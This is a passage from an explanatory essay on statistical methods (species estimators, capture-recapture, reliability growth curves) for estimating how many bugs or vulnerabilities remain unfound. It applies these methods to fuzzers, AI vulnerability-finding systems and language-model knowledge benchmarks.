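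The range of a smoothed forecast grows slowly with the number of samples. Orlitsky and colleagues divide the error by the largest possible number of new items, which is tn for samples of one item each, and square the result. They prove that the average of this squared error is at most about n^(−1/t), even in the worst case, and that no other estimator can do better by more than a constant factor. Keeping the average at a fixed level as t grows requires log n to grow in proportion to t, so an evaluator has to square the number of samples to double the range. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so twenty runs may support a forecast for a few times as many runs, but not for thousands.

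### A lower bound on the total

The ecologist's estimate of the total, which the statistician Anne Chao introduced in 1984, is easiest to derive by supposing that every finding has the same λ. Under the Poisson formula there are then λ singletons for every unseen finding, and λ/2 doubletons for every singleton. The record shows only the ratio of doubletons to singletons. In the invented record it is 12/30 = 0.4, so λ is 0.8. Thirty singletons then imply 30/0.8 = 37.5 unseen findings, which is f₁²/(2f₂). A small correction for the number of runs gives

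(n − 1)/n × f₁²/(2f₂) = 0.95 × 900/24 ≈ 36.

Adding the 60 findings already made gives a total of about 96.

The estimate is a lower bound because real findings differ in difficulty. The findings that no run has made are on average harder than those that one run has made, so their λ is below 0.8 and there are more of them than the calculation gives. Suppose a program contains 100 bugs, of which 50 each turn up in 10% of runs and 50 each turn up in 1%. Twenty runs will find about 53, and Chao's formula, applied to the expected counts, gives a total of 68.

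An improved version in *STADS* also uses the findings made in three and four runs, which raises the bound for the invented record to about 103. For the earlier bound of 96, Chao's usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 74 to 149. This interval accounts only for chance variation in the counts, so the true total could be higher than 149.

No method can derive an upper bound on the total number of bugs from the counts alone. If the codebase contained another thousand bugs, each with a one in 100,000 chance of turning up in a run, 20 runs would find only 0.2 of them on average. The record would probably look the same, even though the total would be over a thousand. To rule this out, an evaluator has to assume that no bug's p is below some minimum. Such bugs have little effect on a forecast for the next 20 runs, because those runs would probably miss them too.

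Chao's estimate can also provide a forecast. If the unseen findings all had the same chance of turning up, and f₀ is their estimated number, then m more runs would bring

f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁/(n·f₀ + f₁))^m]

new findings. The result is 20 for the next 20 runs and 29 for the next 40, reasonably close to the 22 and 33 above. For 2,000 more runs it is 36, because the formula assumes that nothing else exists. Eriksson's forecast for the distant future, which assumes a power law with no finite total, gives about 540. Twenty runs cannot show which is nearer the truth.

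### How errors in the record change the estimates

Mistakes in verifying and merging findings affect all three estimates, but especially the total, because Chao's formula squares the number of singletons. The table applies the formulas to the invented record and to versions of it with small changes.

| Record | Findings | Singletons | Doubletons | New in next run | New in next 20 runs | Total, at least |
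|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 60 | 30 | 12 | 1.5 | 22 | 96 |
| One doubleton mistaken for two singletons | 61 | 32 | 11 | 1.6 | 25 | 105 |
| Two singletons mistaken for one doubleton | 59 | 28 | 13 | 1.4 | 19 | 88 |
| Ten false singletons removed | 50 | 20 | 12 | 1.0 | 12 | 66 |

Removing ten false alarms from the singletons lowers the estimated total by 30, from 96 to 66. Ten of the 30 are the false findings themselves, and the other 20 are unseen findings that the formula had added because of them. A single merging mistake changes the total by eight or nine. Therefore, 96 is a lower bound only if the evaluator has checked the singletons. If ten of them are false, the true total could be well below 96.

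### Use in fuzzing

Fuzzers provide much larger records than these twenty runs, but some computer scientists doubted that any record of tests could support extrapolation. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, quotes John Rushby's 1992 argument that engineers can test a bridge at a few points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them, whereas software can behave differently on two nearly identical inputs. Böhme replies that the species estimators do not assume smoothness, and that typical programs don't resemble the contrived ones that defeat extrapolation.

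In *STADS*, Böhme treats each input as a sample and each path through the program's code as a species. Because each input follows exactly one path, the Good-Turing ratio estimates the probability that the next input finds a new path. The main example is a week-long test of libjpeg-turbo, an image library, with the fuzzer AFL. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, of which 447 were singletons and 70 were doubletons. The ratio 447/63.6 million implies one new path per 142,000 inputs, or about one every minute and a half, although 18 minutes had passed since the last discovery. After 24 hours, the estimate was one every 15 minutes, although AFL had found a path just 31 seconds earlier. In both cases, the time since the last discovery, which many testers watch, was a poor guide to the discovery rate.

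AFL had found no crashes, and *STADS* uses the discovery probability to limit the chance that the next input would cause one. Any input that crashed the program would count as a new species, so a crash can't be more likely than the discovery of a new species. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, this gives a limit of about 8 in 10 million. But for independent inputs, the rule of three from the previous section gives a limit of 2.4 in 100 million, about thirty times lower. The discovery probability is more useful for deciding whether to continue a search that keeps finding new species.

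Chao's estimate of the number of paths was less steady. It was about 6,370 after 12 hours, about 5,200 after 24 hours, and 5,408 after a week, by which time AFL had found 5,392. The 12-hour estimate was nearly a thousand above the week's total, and the 24-hour estimate was too low.

Böhme then ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs. For four of them, the estimated total came within 10% of its final value in the first 12 hours, and for the other two it took 48 hours. The final value was itself an estimate, so this shows how quickly the estimates settled, not whether they were right. The estimates for the encryption library OpenSSL had not settled by the end. Dividing the average number of paths by the average estimated coverage gives a total of roughly 1,200 after six hours, 1,450 after 48 and 1,630 after 100. AFL had found more paths than the six-hour estimate well before the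 campaigns ended. For libxml2, which reads a common document format, the same calculation gives about 11,600 at 100 hours, when AFL had found 7,656 paths. Böhme kept those campaigns going for 800 hours, and they reached 10,846 paths.

Part of the error arises because AFL saves any input that reaches new code and builds later inputs from it. This raises the chance of finding neighbouring paths, which breaks the assumption that each p stays fixed. In the libjpeg-turbo test, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 shortly before six hours, then rose steeply. Ten minutes into the test, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Such jumps become rarer as AFL finds new paths less often. From 18 hours onwards, forecasts of the number of paths up to four hours ahead were within 2% on average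 for all six programs.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this problem adaptive bias and offers estimators designed to handle it. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) studies how well a tester can predict the discovery rate later in a campaign. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues examine a proposal that the bias is smallest when there are as many singletons as doubletons. Independent runs of an AI model avoid adaptive bias.

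The Good-Turing ratio can also mislead when one input reaches many pieces of code at once, as one AI run may make many findings. The ratio then gives the expected number of new pieces, which can be far higher than the chance of reaching anything new. Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* gives an estimator that accounts for these connections and has a median error one-fifth as large. A tester who waited for the ordinary ratio to fall below a chosen limit would test seven times longer than one who used this estimator.

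### Estimating how much a language model knows

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied smoothing to language models. Their method, KnowSum, estimates how many items of a given kind a model could name, including those it has not named yet. For mathematics, they gave each model the same prompt 30,000 times, asking for 20 theorems each time. They kept only the names they could find on Wikipedia or two mathematical websites, and merged names that led to the same page. They then counted how often each theorem appeared and applied Efron and Thisted's formula with t = 100 to forecast how many new theorems a hundred times as many queries would add. For diseases, they asked 3,000 times for 50 names and checked the answers against a standard medical list.

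All nine models are now old. GPT-4o named fewer theorems than GPT-3.5 (702 compared with 868), but its estimated total was higher (1,189 compared with 1,064). Llama 3 70B named 1,777 diseases, and its estimated total was 7,564.

Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of the data and forecasting it from the remaining half, third or quarter of the answers. The forecasts closely matched the true counts. These tests reach only t = 3, and they did not compare any of the estimates at t = 100 with a known total. The medical list contains 11,872 diseases, but nobody knows how many of them Llama 3 70B could name.

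Li and colleagues estimated totals for both narrow and wide categories, which allows another check on the published figures. Every theorem also counts as a mathematical concept, and every anatomical disease counts as a disease, so the narrow total can't exceed the wide one. Yet for three models, the estimated narrow total is larger than the estimated wide total.

| Model | Narrow category | Named | Estimated total | Wide category | Named | Estimated total |
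|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Anatomical diseases | 489 | 1,723 | All diseases | 859 | 1,276 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Theorems | 148 | 241 | All mathematical concepts | 162 | 203 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Theorems | 100 | 515 | All mathematical concepts | 122 | 478 |

At least one estimate in each row must be wrong, and the error could be large. One likely cause is the choice of k, which limits how many terms of the series count. Li and colleagues chose 6, 8 or 10 by testing which best predicted hidden data, but a value that works well for short forecasts may not suit long ones. On the invented record of 20 runs, the three values give nearly the same forecasts for the next 20 runs: 22.4, 22.6 and 22.7 new findings. For the next 2,000 runs (t = 100), they give 93, 130 and 202. Li and colleagues report that their theorem estimates depended much less on k, as expected with far more data.

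They chose t = 100 partly because the estimates stopped rising at about t = 80. But with k fixed, the formula has to flatten, whatever the model knows. As t grows, it approaches

C(k, 1)·f₁ − C(k, 2)·f₂ + C(k, 3)·f₃ − …,

which does not contain t. The plateau is therefore no evidence that the model has little left to name.

The mathematical guarantee is also no help for forecasts this far beyond the sample. With 600,000 names and t = 100, the bound for the Efron-Thisted formula is about 0.8 on Orlitsky and colleagues' scale of squared error, which is worse than the 0.25 guaranteed by always guessing half of the largest possible number of new items. The 20 names in one answer are also not independent samples, so the 600,000 names contain less information than 600,000 independent samples would. KnowSum's short forecasts are well supported, but its totals are rough extrapolations that depend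 on the formula and its settings.

Even a correct total would apply only to the prompt and sampling settings used to produce it. Clearer instructions, longer lists and greater randomness in sampling all raised both the number of items named and the estimated total. Li and colleagues also point out that a model can name a theorem without understanding it. An evaluator who used KnowSum to count the dangerous chemicals a model can name would learn little about whether the model could help someone make them.

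Newer work with language models uses the estimators to extrapolate over shorter distances. *Forking* uses text from a model's training data to estimate how often a familiar phrase will continue in a way that does not appear in the data. The estimates correctly fall as phrases become more common, but they are too low throughout.

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) apply Chao's formula to the search for better prompts. They collect short instructions from the web, a language model and an existing program that improves prompts, and keep those that reliably improve a model's results. The numbers of instructions found once and twice give a lower bound on how many useful ones exist. They then fit a curve to the improvement so far and extend it to that number to estimate how well the best prompt would do. When they test the curve on earlier parts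 of their searches, its error is negligible up to eight instructions ahead.

Spangher and colleagues state that their estimate covers only what these sources would eventually produce. It leaves out changes that do not break down into short instructions, such as a different tone. An undiscovered instruction might also have an unusually large effect. They tried to rule this out by fitting a distribution to the largest improvements they had seen, but the fit failed.

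## Using the overlap between separate searches

The species estimators treat every run as a repeat of the same search. If an evaluator instead has two different searches of one program, perhaps one by a language model and one by a fuzzer, they can use the number of bugs both found to estimate how many both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

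### Marking and recapturing

The security researcher Dan Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains the method with frogs. Catch n₁ frogs in a pond, mark them and let them go. After a week, catch n₂ frogs and count the m that carry a mark. If the frogs have mixed, the marked share of the second catch should match the marked share of the whole pond:

m/n₂ = n₁/N,

where N is the number of frogs in the pond. Solving for N gives n₁n₂/m, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Geer's example has catches of 41 and 62 with 6 marked frogs in the second, so N is about 424.

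A small overlap makes this figure unstable. With 5 marked frogs the estimate would be 508, and with 7 it would be 363. Bad luck in one direction raises the estimate more than bad luck in the other lowers it, so the average is too high, and with no marked frogs there is no estimate at all. Chapman's correction for small samples is

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1,

which gives 377 frogs. The usual formula for its standard error gives about 115, so the pond could easily hold 250 frogs or 500.

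*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) considers two authors looking for papers to include in a literature survey. It argues that Chapman's formula does not strictly apply when searchers look for everything instead of stopping at a fixed number. For the bug counts below, the two formulas' estimates differ by at most about 5%, much less than the standard error.

### When the estimate is too low or too high

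The method assumes that no bugs are added to or removed from the program between the searches, and that the evaluator can tell when two reports describe the same bug. If the evaluator counts a shared bug as two because its reports have different crash signatures, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total rises. The searches must also be independent, so that one search finding a bug doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. At least one search must be equally likely to find every bug.

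A short calculation shows why one such search is enough. Let a be the chance that the first search finds a particular bug and b the chance that the second does. The expected overlap is the sum of a × b over all N bugs, which equals N times the product of the two averages plus N times the covariance of a and b. The covariance is positive if bugs that are easy for one search tend to be easy for the other. Leaving chance variation aside, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is therefore

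N / (1 + cov(a, b) / (average a × average b)).

If a is the same for every bug, the covariance is zero and the estimate is right, however uneven b is.

Suppose a program has 100 bugs, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each of two searches has an 80% chance of finding any given easy bug and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. On average, each search finds 45 bugs and the two have 32.5 in common, so the estimated total is 62. If instead the bugs that are easy for one search are hard for the other, each search still finds 45, but they have only 8 in common, and the estimate is 253. The estimate is too low when the searches tend to find the same bugs and too high when they tend to find different ones. Adding 50 bugs that neither search could find would not change either estimate.

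Two runs of the same model have the same strengths and weaknesses, so their overlap can only give a lower bound on the total. (If the runs are equally large, Chao's formula from the previous section gives exactly n₁n₂/m.) With two different tools, the estimate might be too high or too low, and the evaluator often can't tell which.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects any use of the method for fuzzing, because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability and because program outputs are not statistically independent. Carefully merging duplicate crashes can solve much of the first problem. Dependence is harder to deal with, because even searches that share no information will overlap more than the method assumes if the same bugs are easy for each of them to find.

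### A fuzzer and a language model on the same code

In the comparison described earlier, Groß, of Google's security team Project Zero, also measured the overlap between the findings of the fuzzer Fuzzilli and the AI system BigSleep. Both search V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually starts testing a code change within a few hours. BigSleep reviews new changes once a day and writes a test case to demonstrate each bug it finds. From April to September 2026, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with a 25% overlap.

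To estimate the total, an evaluator has to know what the 25% is a share of. If it is a share of all the distinct vulnerabilities, the systems had about 16 in common. If it is a share of the average of the two counts, which is 41, they had about 10 in common. The table shows how much this changes the total, and includes a row for 25 shared vulnerabilities.

| Found by both | Distinct vulnerabilities found | Lincoln-Petersen total | Chapman total | Standard error |
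|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 167 | 158 | 34 |
| 16 | 66 | 104 | 102 | 14 |
| 25 | 57 | 67 | 66 | 5 |

With 10 shared, about 95 vulnerabilities would remain unseen. With 25 shared, it would be about 10.

Groß warns that comparing production reports tends to underestimate the overlap. One cause is missed duplicates, such as the Fuzzilli report mentioned earlier, which was closed the day it was opened. Such a report has no fix of its own, so it is not counted, and if the matching report came from the other system, the bug is counted only for that system. Quick repairs would have a similar effect, because once developers fix a bug that Fuzzilli reported, BigSleep can no longer find it. The method assumes that the set of bugs stays the same, which is not true of a program that changes every day.

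Project Zero therefore ran dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to measure how many both approaches could in theory find, and found an overlap of roughly 60%. Applied to the average count of 41, that would mean about 25 shared vulnerabilities, as in the last row of the table. The total of 67 is only an illustration, because the experiments used a different set of vulnerabilities. Groß's conclusion that developers should use both methods does not depend on the total, since at either figure a substantial portion of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of them.

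### Checking the estimate against a known total

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities V8 contained. *CRSBench Results*, from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, reports a comparison on a benchmark known to contain 304 vulnerabilities. In three trials per task, a fuzzer found 80 of them, and an AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, found 244, including 74 that the fuzzer also found.

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 80 × 244/74, or about 264. The two tools found 250 between them, so an evaluator would have expected about 14 more, but there were 54. The standard error is only about 7, so the true total of 304 is almost six standard errors above the estimate, and a confidence interval would not have shown that the estimate was so far off.

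The fuzzer's bugs were a poor sample of all 304. The agent found 93% of the fuzzer's bugs but only 80% of the full set, because most of what the fuzzer could find was also easy for the agent. One might have expected the opposite, since a fuzzer and a language model search in very different ways, and specialisation would push the estimate up.

### Three or more searches

With more searches, an evaluator can fit models that allow for some of these differences. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes four such models, which software engineers adopted from biology. Each specifies the chance that search i finds bug j.

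| Model | Chance of finding the bug | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | p | Nothing |
| Mt | pᵢ | How good the search is |
| Mh | pⱼ | How easy the bug is |
| Mth | pᵢ × pⱼ | Both |

Under Mt, a search that finds nᵢ of the N bugs misses any given bug with probability 1 − nᵢ/N. If the searches find D distinct bugs altogether, the number that escaped them all should satisfy

N − D = N × (1 − n₁/N) × (1 − n₂/N) × (1 − n₃/N) × …,

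with one factor for each search. A computer can find the N that fits. With two searches, the equation reduces to Lincoln-Petersen.

The jackknife is the most widely recommended estimator for Mh. It extrapolates from the average number of findings that would be lost by leaving out one of the k searches, which is the number of singletons divided by k. Its simplest form adds (k − 1)/k times the number of singletons to the number of findings. For the invented record of 20 runs, this gives 60 + 0.95 × 30, or about 89, somewhat below Chao's 96.

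Even Mth does not cover specialisation. It multiplies a search's general ability by a bug's general ease, so a search that is better at one kind of bug has to be better at every kind. Other models describe the dependence directly. With three searches, for instance, one can assume that the link between the first two is equally strong among the bugs that the third found and among those it missed. The number missed by all three is then

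(n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁ × n₁₁₁) / (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁),

where n₁₁₀, for example, is the number of bugs found by the first and second searches but not the third. No data can confirm the assumption, because it concerns the very bugs that nobody has found.

We can compare these methods by running a third identical search on the program with 50 easy bugs and 50 hard ones. The three searches find about 63 bugs. The Mt equation estimates a total of 65, the jackknife 74, and the formula that allows for dependence 78, all well below the true total of 100. The more flexible methods come closer, but three searches that each have a 10% chance of finding any given hard bug provide little information about how many hard bugs there are.

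### The record in software inspection

Software engineers have used overlap to estimate the number of defects in a program since the 1970s. Briand and colleagues trace the idea to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting artificial defects in a program before testing it. If testers find half of the planted defects, they have presumably found about half of the real ones. Later writers objected that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones, which makes the estimated total too low. In 1973 Basin used the defects found by another tester instead of planted ones.

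In the 1990s the method spread to inspections, in which several people read a document separately and list its defects. Vander Wiel and Votta simulated such inspections in 1993 and found that Mt did better than Mh, and that sorting defects into groups of similar difficulty improved Mt further. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, tested grouping with readers who looked for language mistakes in a text. According to Briand and colleagues, the estimates were too low without grouping. They were closer but still too low when mistakes found by more than 40% of readers were separated from the others, and too high when mistakes found by a single reader were treated as their own group.

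Briand and colleagues ran a larger test with records from a NASA centre, where six to eight professionals had inspected each requirements document. The documents contained between 15 and 29 known defects. The researchers formed every possible team of a given size and compared each team's estimate with the true number. Most estimates were too low. With two or three inspectors, no method met their standard of a typical error within 20% and no extreme outliers. The jackknife was typically 27% too low with three inspectors. Chao's estimators were closer on average but occasionally far off, and one estimate from three inspectors was 15 times the true number.

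Some researchers recommended using at least four inspectors and the jackknife estimator. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reviewed the first decade of this work and found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife. However, *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* got the best results with estimators based on sample coverage, the approach behind the Good-Turing ratio.

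Estimates are often too low, but not always. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used real requirements documents with naturally occurring defects and found that the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* reports that extreme errors occur in both directions, so it is unclear whether to trust any particular estimate. An evaluator therefore can't correct an estimate by adding a standard percentage.

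In 2015, Geer knew of nobody who had applied the method to undiscovered vulnerabilities. He wanted to use it to find out whether vulnerabilities are sparse, in which case each repair makes software noticeably safer, or so dense that one repair hardly matters. He proposed hiring three or more teams to attack the same target independently, or three or more firms to analyse the same code.

### Ten models and 95 known vulnerabilities

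AI models make it cheap to carry out something like Geer's proposal. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten small, inexpensive models on 95 vulnerabilities in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. Their company, AISLE, had found all 95 with its own AI system. The models received the files to examine, and each made four passes with a short briefing about the code and four without. A larger model judged the reports and gave credit only to those that identified the right code, the cause, the conditions for an attack and the consequences.

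For every model, four passes found about 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities than one. The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 in four passes. One pass from each of the four leading models found slightly more, 68 on average. Mixing models also saved money. Twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while GPT-5.6 luna's four passes cost $128.

Together, the forty passes with the briefing found 84 of the 95 vulnerabilities, so no model found the other 11. Without the briefing, no model found 16 of them. Counting each model's four passes with the briefing as one search, the ten searches found 65, 62, 58, 56, 52, 50, 47, 46, 40 and 38 vulnerabilities. Putting these numbers and D = 84 into the Mt equation gives an estimated total of 84.005, so an evaluator who trusted the estimate would have concluded that no vulnerabilities were left to find.

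The equation fails because it treats every vulnerability as equally easy to find. If that were true and the models were independent, the expected number of vulnerabilities missed by all ten models would be only 0.03 out of 95, and the expected number found by all ten would be only about 0.2. The actual numbers were 11 and 21.

Difficulty depended strongly on the programming language. The median model found 81% of the vulnerabilities in JavaScript but 31% of those in C, and 9 of the 11 that every model missed were in C. Sorting the vulnerabilities by language, as Vander Wiel and Votta's advice would suggest, would not have solved the problem, because difficulty also varies a great deal within C. The models together found 36 of the 45 vulnerabilities in C. If each of ten searches had found 14, the median number, the Mt equation would put the total just above 36.

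The models also shared prompts and the program that ran them, and Simecek and colleagues describe them as ten configurations of a single analyser. That shared set-up may have caused some of the 11 misses, since AISLE's own system had found all 11. The projects probably contain other vulnerabilities that neither AISLE nor the models have found, so the estimate of 84 may be even further below the true total than it is below 95.

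### Removing bugs between searches

Developers usually fix bugs as they find them, so a later search cannot find them again and there is no overlap to measure. For this case Geer describes removal-capture, which uses the fall in the catch between two searches of equal effort. If each search finds the same fraction q of the bugs that are present, the first finds n₁ = qN and the second finds n₂ = q(N − n₁). Eliminating q gives

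N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂).

Catches of 78 and then 57 imply a total of about 290. When the second catch is almost as large as the first, a small change in it greatly changes the estimate. In *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, Aggarwal and Singh imagine an AI system that finds 800 vulnerabilities and then 720, which implies a total of 8,000. If the second search had found 760, the estimate would have been 16,000.

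Easy bugs cause the same error as before. The first search removes most of them, so the number of bugs found drops more in the second search than it would if all bugs were equally hard, and the program seems to have fewer bugs left than it does. In the example with 50 easy bugs and 50 hard ones, the first search would find 45 and the second 12.5, and the estimate would again be 62.

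## Fitting growth models to bugs found over time

Capture-recapture and the species estimators require a record of which runs produced each finding. Sometimes an evaluator has only a running total, such as the number of bugs found after each week of testing or each million tokens. Software engineers have fitted curves to such totals since the 1970s. They call these curves reliability growth models, because a program becomes more reliable as testers find and fix its bugs.

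Engineers used these models to make practical decisions. *Using Software Reliability Models to Predict Field Failure Rates* (1988) applied one to AT&T's telephone switching systems, which had several million lines of code. The company needed to judge when its software was ready for use and what resources it would need to handle customers' problems. Both judgments depend on how often the software will fail in the near future, which is easier to forecast than the total number of bugs.

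### A formula with a ceiling and two without

The best-known growth model comes from Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*. The expected number of bugs found by time t is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)),

where a is the expected total number of bugs and b is the rate at which testing finds any one of them. The formula assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find. New bugs then turn up at a rate of b times the number still hidden, which is a − m(t). Each discovery lowers this rate by the same amount, b, and the rate reaches zero once testers have found all a bugs.

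In the model of Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, each discovery instead lowers the rate by the same percentage. If the rate starts at s, it is s·e^(−θm) after m discoveries, where θ sets the size of the drop. Solving for m gives

m(t) = (1/θ) × ln(1 + sθt).

A rate that falls by a percentage never reaches zero, so this curve rises more and more slowly but has no ceiling. Time here means execution time, the time the software spends running, because a program cannot fail when it isn't running. For tests of AI models, the equivalent is the number of runs or tokens.

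A third common choice is the power law, m(t) = A·t^β, with β between 0 and 1. ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* gives the corresponding discovery rate as proportional to t^(β−1). With β = 0.5, ten times as much testing finds about three times as many bugs. Zeil's *Software Reliability Modeling* (2012) classes both the logarithmic model and Duane's power-law model as infinite-failure models.

### Why a mix of easy and hard bugs slows the curve

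Miller (1986), in *Exponential order statistic models of software reliability growth*, showed that all three formulas are special cases of one model, in which each bug has its own discovery rate r. A bug with rate r is still hidden at time t with probability e^(−rt), so the expected number found is the sum, over all bugs, of

1 − e^(−rt).

If every bug has the same discovery rate, the expected number of bugs found over time follows the Goel-Okumoto curve. If the rates differ, testers tend to find the easy bugs first, and the average rate of the hidden bugs falls at a speed equal to the variance of their rates.

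Suppose a program has 50 bugs with a detection rate of 0.2 per run and 50 with a rate of 0.02. The average rate is 0.11 at the start. After ten runs, about 7 easy bugs and 41 hard ones remain, and their average rate is 0.046. The runs have found 52 bugs, but would have found 67 if all 100 bugs had a rate of 0.11.

The logarithmic curve follows from a particular mix of rates. Let the number of bugs with rates near r be proportional to c·e^(−hr)/r, for constants c and h. The discovery rate at time t is then the integral of c·e^(−r(t+h)) over all r, which is c/(t + h). Adding up this rate from time 0 to t gives

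c × ln(1 + t/h),

which is the Musa-Okumoto formula with c = 1/θ and h = 1/(sθ). Among rare bugs, this mix has equal numbers in each tenfold range: as many with rates between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.0001 and 0.001, and so on without end. For a power law, each lower range contains 10^β times as many bugs as the one above it. An evaluator who chooses a growth model is therefore making an assumption about bugs that are too rare for the runs to have found.

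Miller's *Making statistical inferences about software reliability* uses the same model to show how hard it is to verify statistically that safety-critical software, such as an airliner's digital avionics, is extremely reliable.

### The exponential cost of new bugs

Fuzzers provide evidence about which mix is realistic. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, tested two fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. To estimate how many more bugs a tester with more machines would find in the same time, they simulated twice as many machines by halving every recorded time. This assumes that the machines share their discoveries without overhead.

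The number of additional vulnerabilities found rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines. A straight line explained 97–99% of the variation on 25 programs with at least one known vulnerability each. Each further vulnerability therefore required multiplying the number of machines by a roughly constant factor. If a hundredfold increase in machines finds five new bugs, finding the next five takes another hundredfold increase. Finding the same bugs sooner takes far fewer additional machines. It took 512 machines less than a minute to find the vulnerabilities that one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

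Böhme and Falk attribute the straight line to variation between bugs in p, the chance that one input triggers a given bug. The chance of having found a bug rises from about 10% to 95% as the number of inputs grows from 0.1/p to 3/p. If the values of p are spread evenly over the powers of ten, each tenfold increase in testing finds about the same number of new bugs, which produces the logarithmic curve. A simulation with 1,000 discoverable items spread in this way also produced a nearly straight line. That line could not rise above 1,000, so a straight line over the observed range is not evidence that the total is infinite.

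The slope can also change. Late in the test on libxml2, the code coverage of the fuzzer AFL rose unexpectedly, so Böhme and Falk extended the runs to three months. The curve from the longer runs had two straight stretches instead of one. Sharing also matters, since 32 fuzzers that did not exchange useful inputs did little better than 32 that used no feedback. An attacker whose agents share notes could therefore have a steeper curve than an evaluator measures from independent runs.

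A flat fuzzing curve is also weak evidence about what other tools can find. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the inputs a fuzzer had collected in 72 hours on each of 11 programs, by which time its coverage had largely levelled off. In 12 hours per program, the five agents closed an average of 25% to 31% of the remaining gap to full coverage. Together they found 13 distinct confirmed bugs in six of the programs.

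### Three curves through the same record

The invented record of 20 runs has 60 findings, and the Good-Turing estimate of its current discovery rate is 1.5 new findings per run. Each of the three growth formulas has two constants, so an evaluator can make each curve match both the total and the rate exactly.

For the Goel-Okumoto curve, dividing the rate by the total gives b/(e^(20b) − 1) = 1.5/60, so b = 0.063 and the ceiling a is about 84. The logarithmic curve is 37.65 × ln(1 + t/5.1), so each finding lowers the discovery rate by about 2.6%. The power law has β = 20 × 1.5/60 = 0.5. The table compares the three curves with the averages from the record. Its last column shows a hypothetical program with exactly 115 bugs: 25 with an 18% chance each of turning up in a run, and 90 with a 2.5% chance each.

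| Runs | Record | Goel-Okumoto | Logarithmic | Power law | 115 bugs of two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| 5 | 26 | 23 | 26 | 30 | 26 |
| 10 | 41 | 39 | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | | 77 | 82 | 85 | 82 |
| 200 | | 84 | 139 | 190 | 114 |
| 2,000 | | 84 | 225 | 600 | 115 |

The three growth curves differ by only three findings at ten runs, but at 200 runs the power law gives more than twice as many findings as Goel-Okumoto. An evaluator with only the totals from the tenth run onwards would have little basis for choosing between them.

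The early runs help somewhat in choosing between the models. An average run makes 6.75 findings, so the power law's estimate of 13 for one run is clearly too high, and the Goel-Okumoto estimate of 5 is rather low. The Goel-Okumoto ceiling of 84 is also below Chao's lower bound of 96, as expected from a formula that ignores differences in difficulty. The logarithmic curve and the program with 115 bugs both match the record at every point. They still agree at 40 runs, so doubling the number of runs might not distinguish them, but the logarithmic curve passes 115 findings after about 100 runs and keeps rising. A good fit to the data therefore cannot show whether there is a ceiling.

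### A real case with three different totals

The same disagreement appears in PROBE, the bug-finding benchmark by Paina and colleagues. They took snapshots of 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories at the start of 2025. Language models then went through 13,254 later code changes to identify bugs that were already in the snapshots and that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. This produced a reference set of 2,457 bugs. The researchers checked 100 of them by hand and rejected 12.

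Maintainers had not fixed every bug by the end of the 18 months, so Paina and colleagues fitted exponential, Weibull and lognormal curves to the timing of the fixes. They measured time in bug-fixing changes instead of days because the number of such changes varied more than twofold from month to month. The exponential curve has the Goel-Okumoto shape. The Weibull curve lets the rate of fixing for each remaining bug rise or fall over time, and the lognormal curve allows a much longer tail.

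To test the curves, they fitted each one to the first half of the record and calculated how many fixes should fall in the second half, which actually had 1,049. The calculation used the known total for the whole period, so it tested only the timing. The other columns come from fits to the full record and assume that maintainers keep working at the same pace.

| Curve | Fixes in the second half | Fixed within 5 years | Fixed within 10 years | Fixed eventually |
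|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 928 | 5,195 | 7,197 | 13,030 |
| Weibull | 957 | 5,326 | 7,471 | 15,089 |
| Lognormal | 1,008 | 5,884 | 9,389 | 747,859 |

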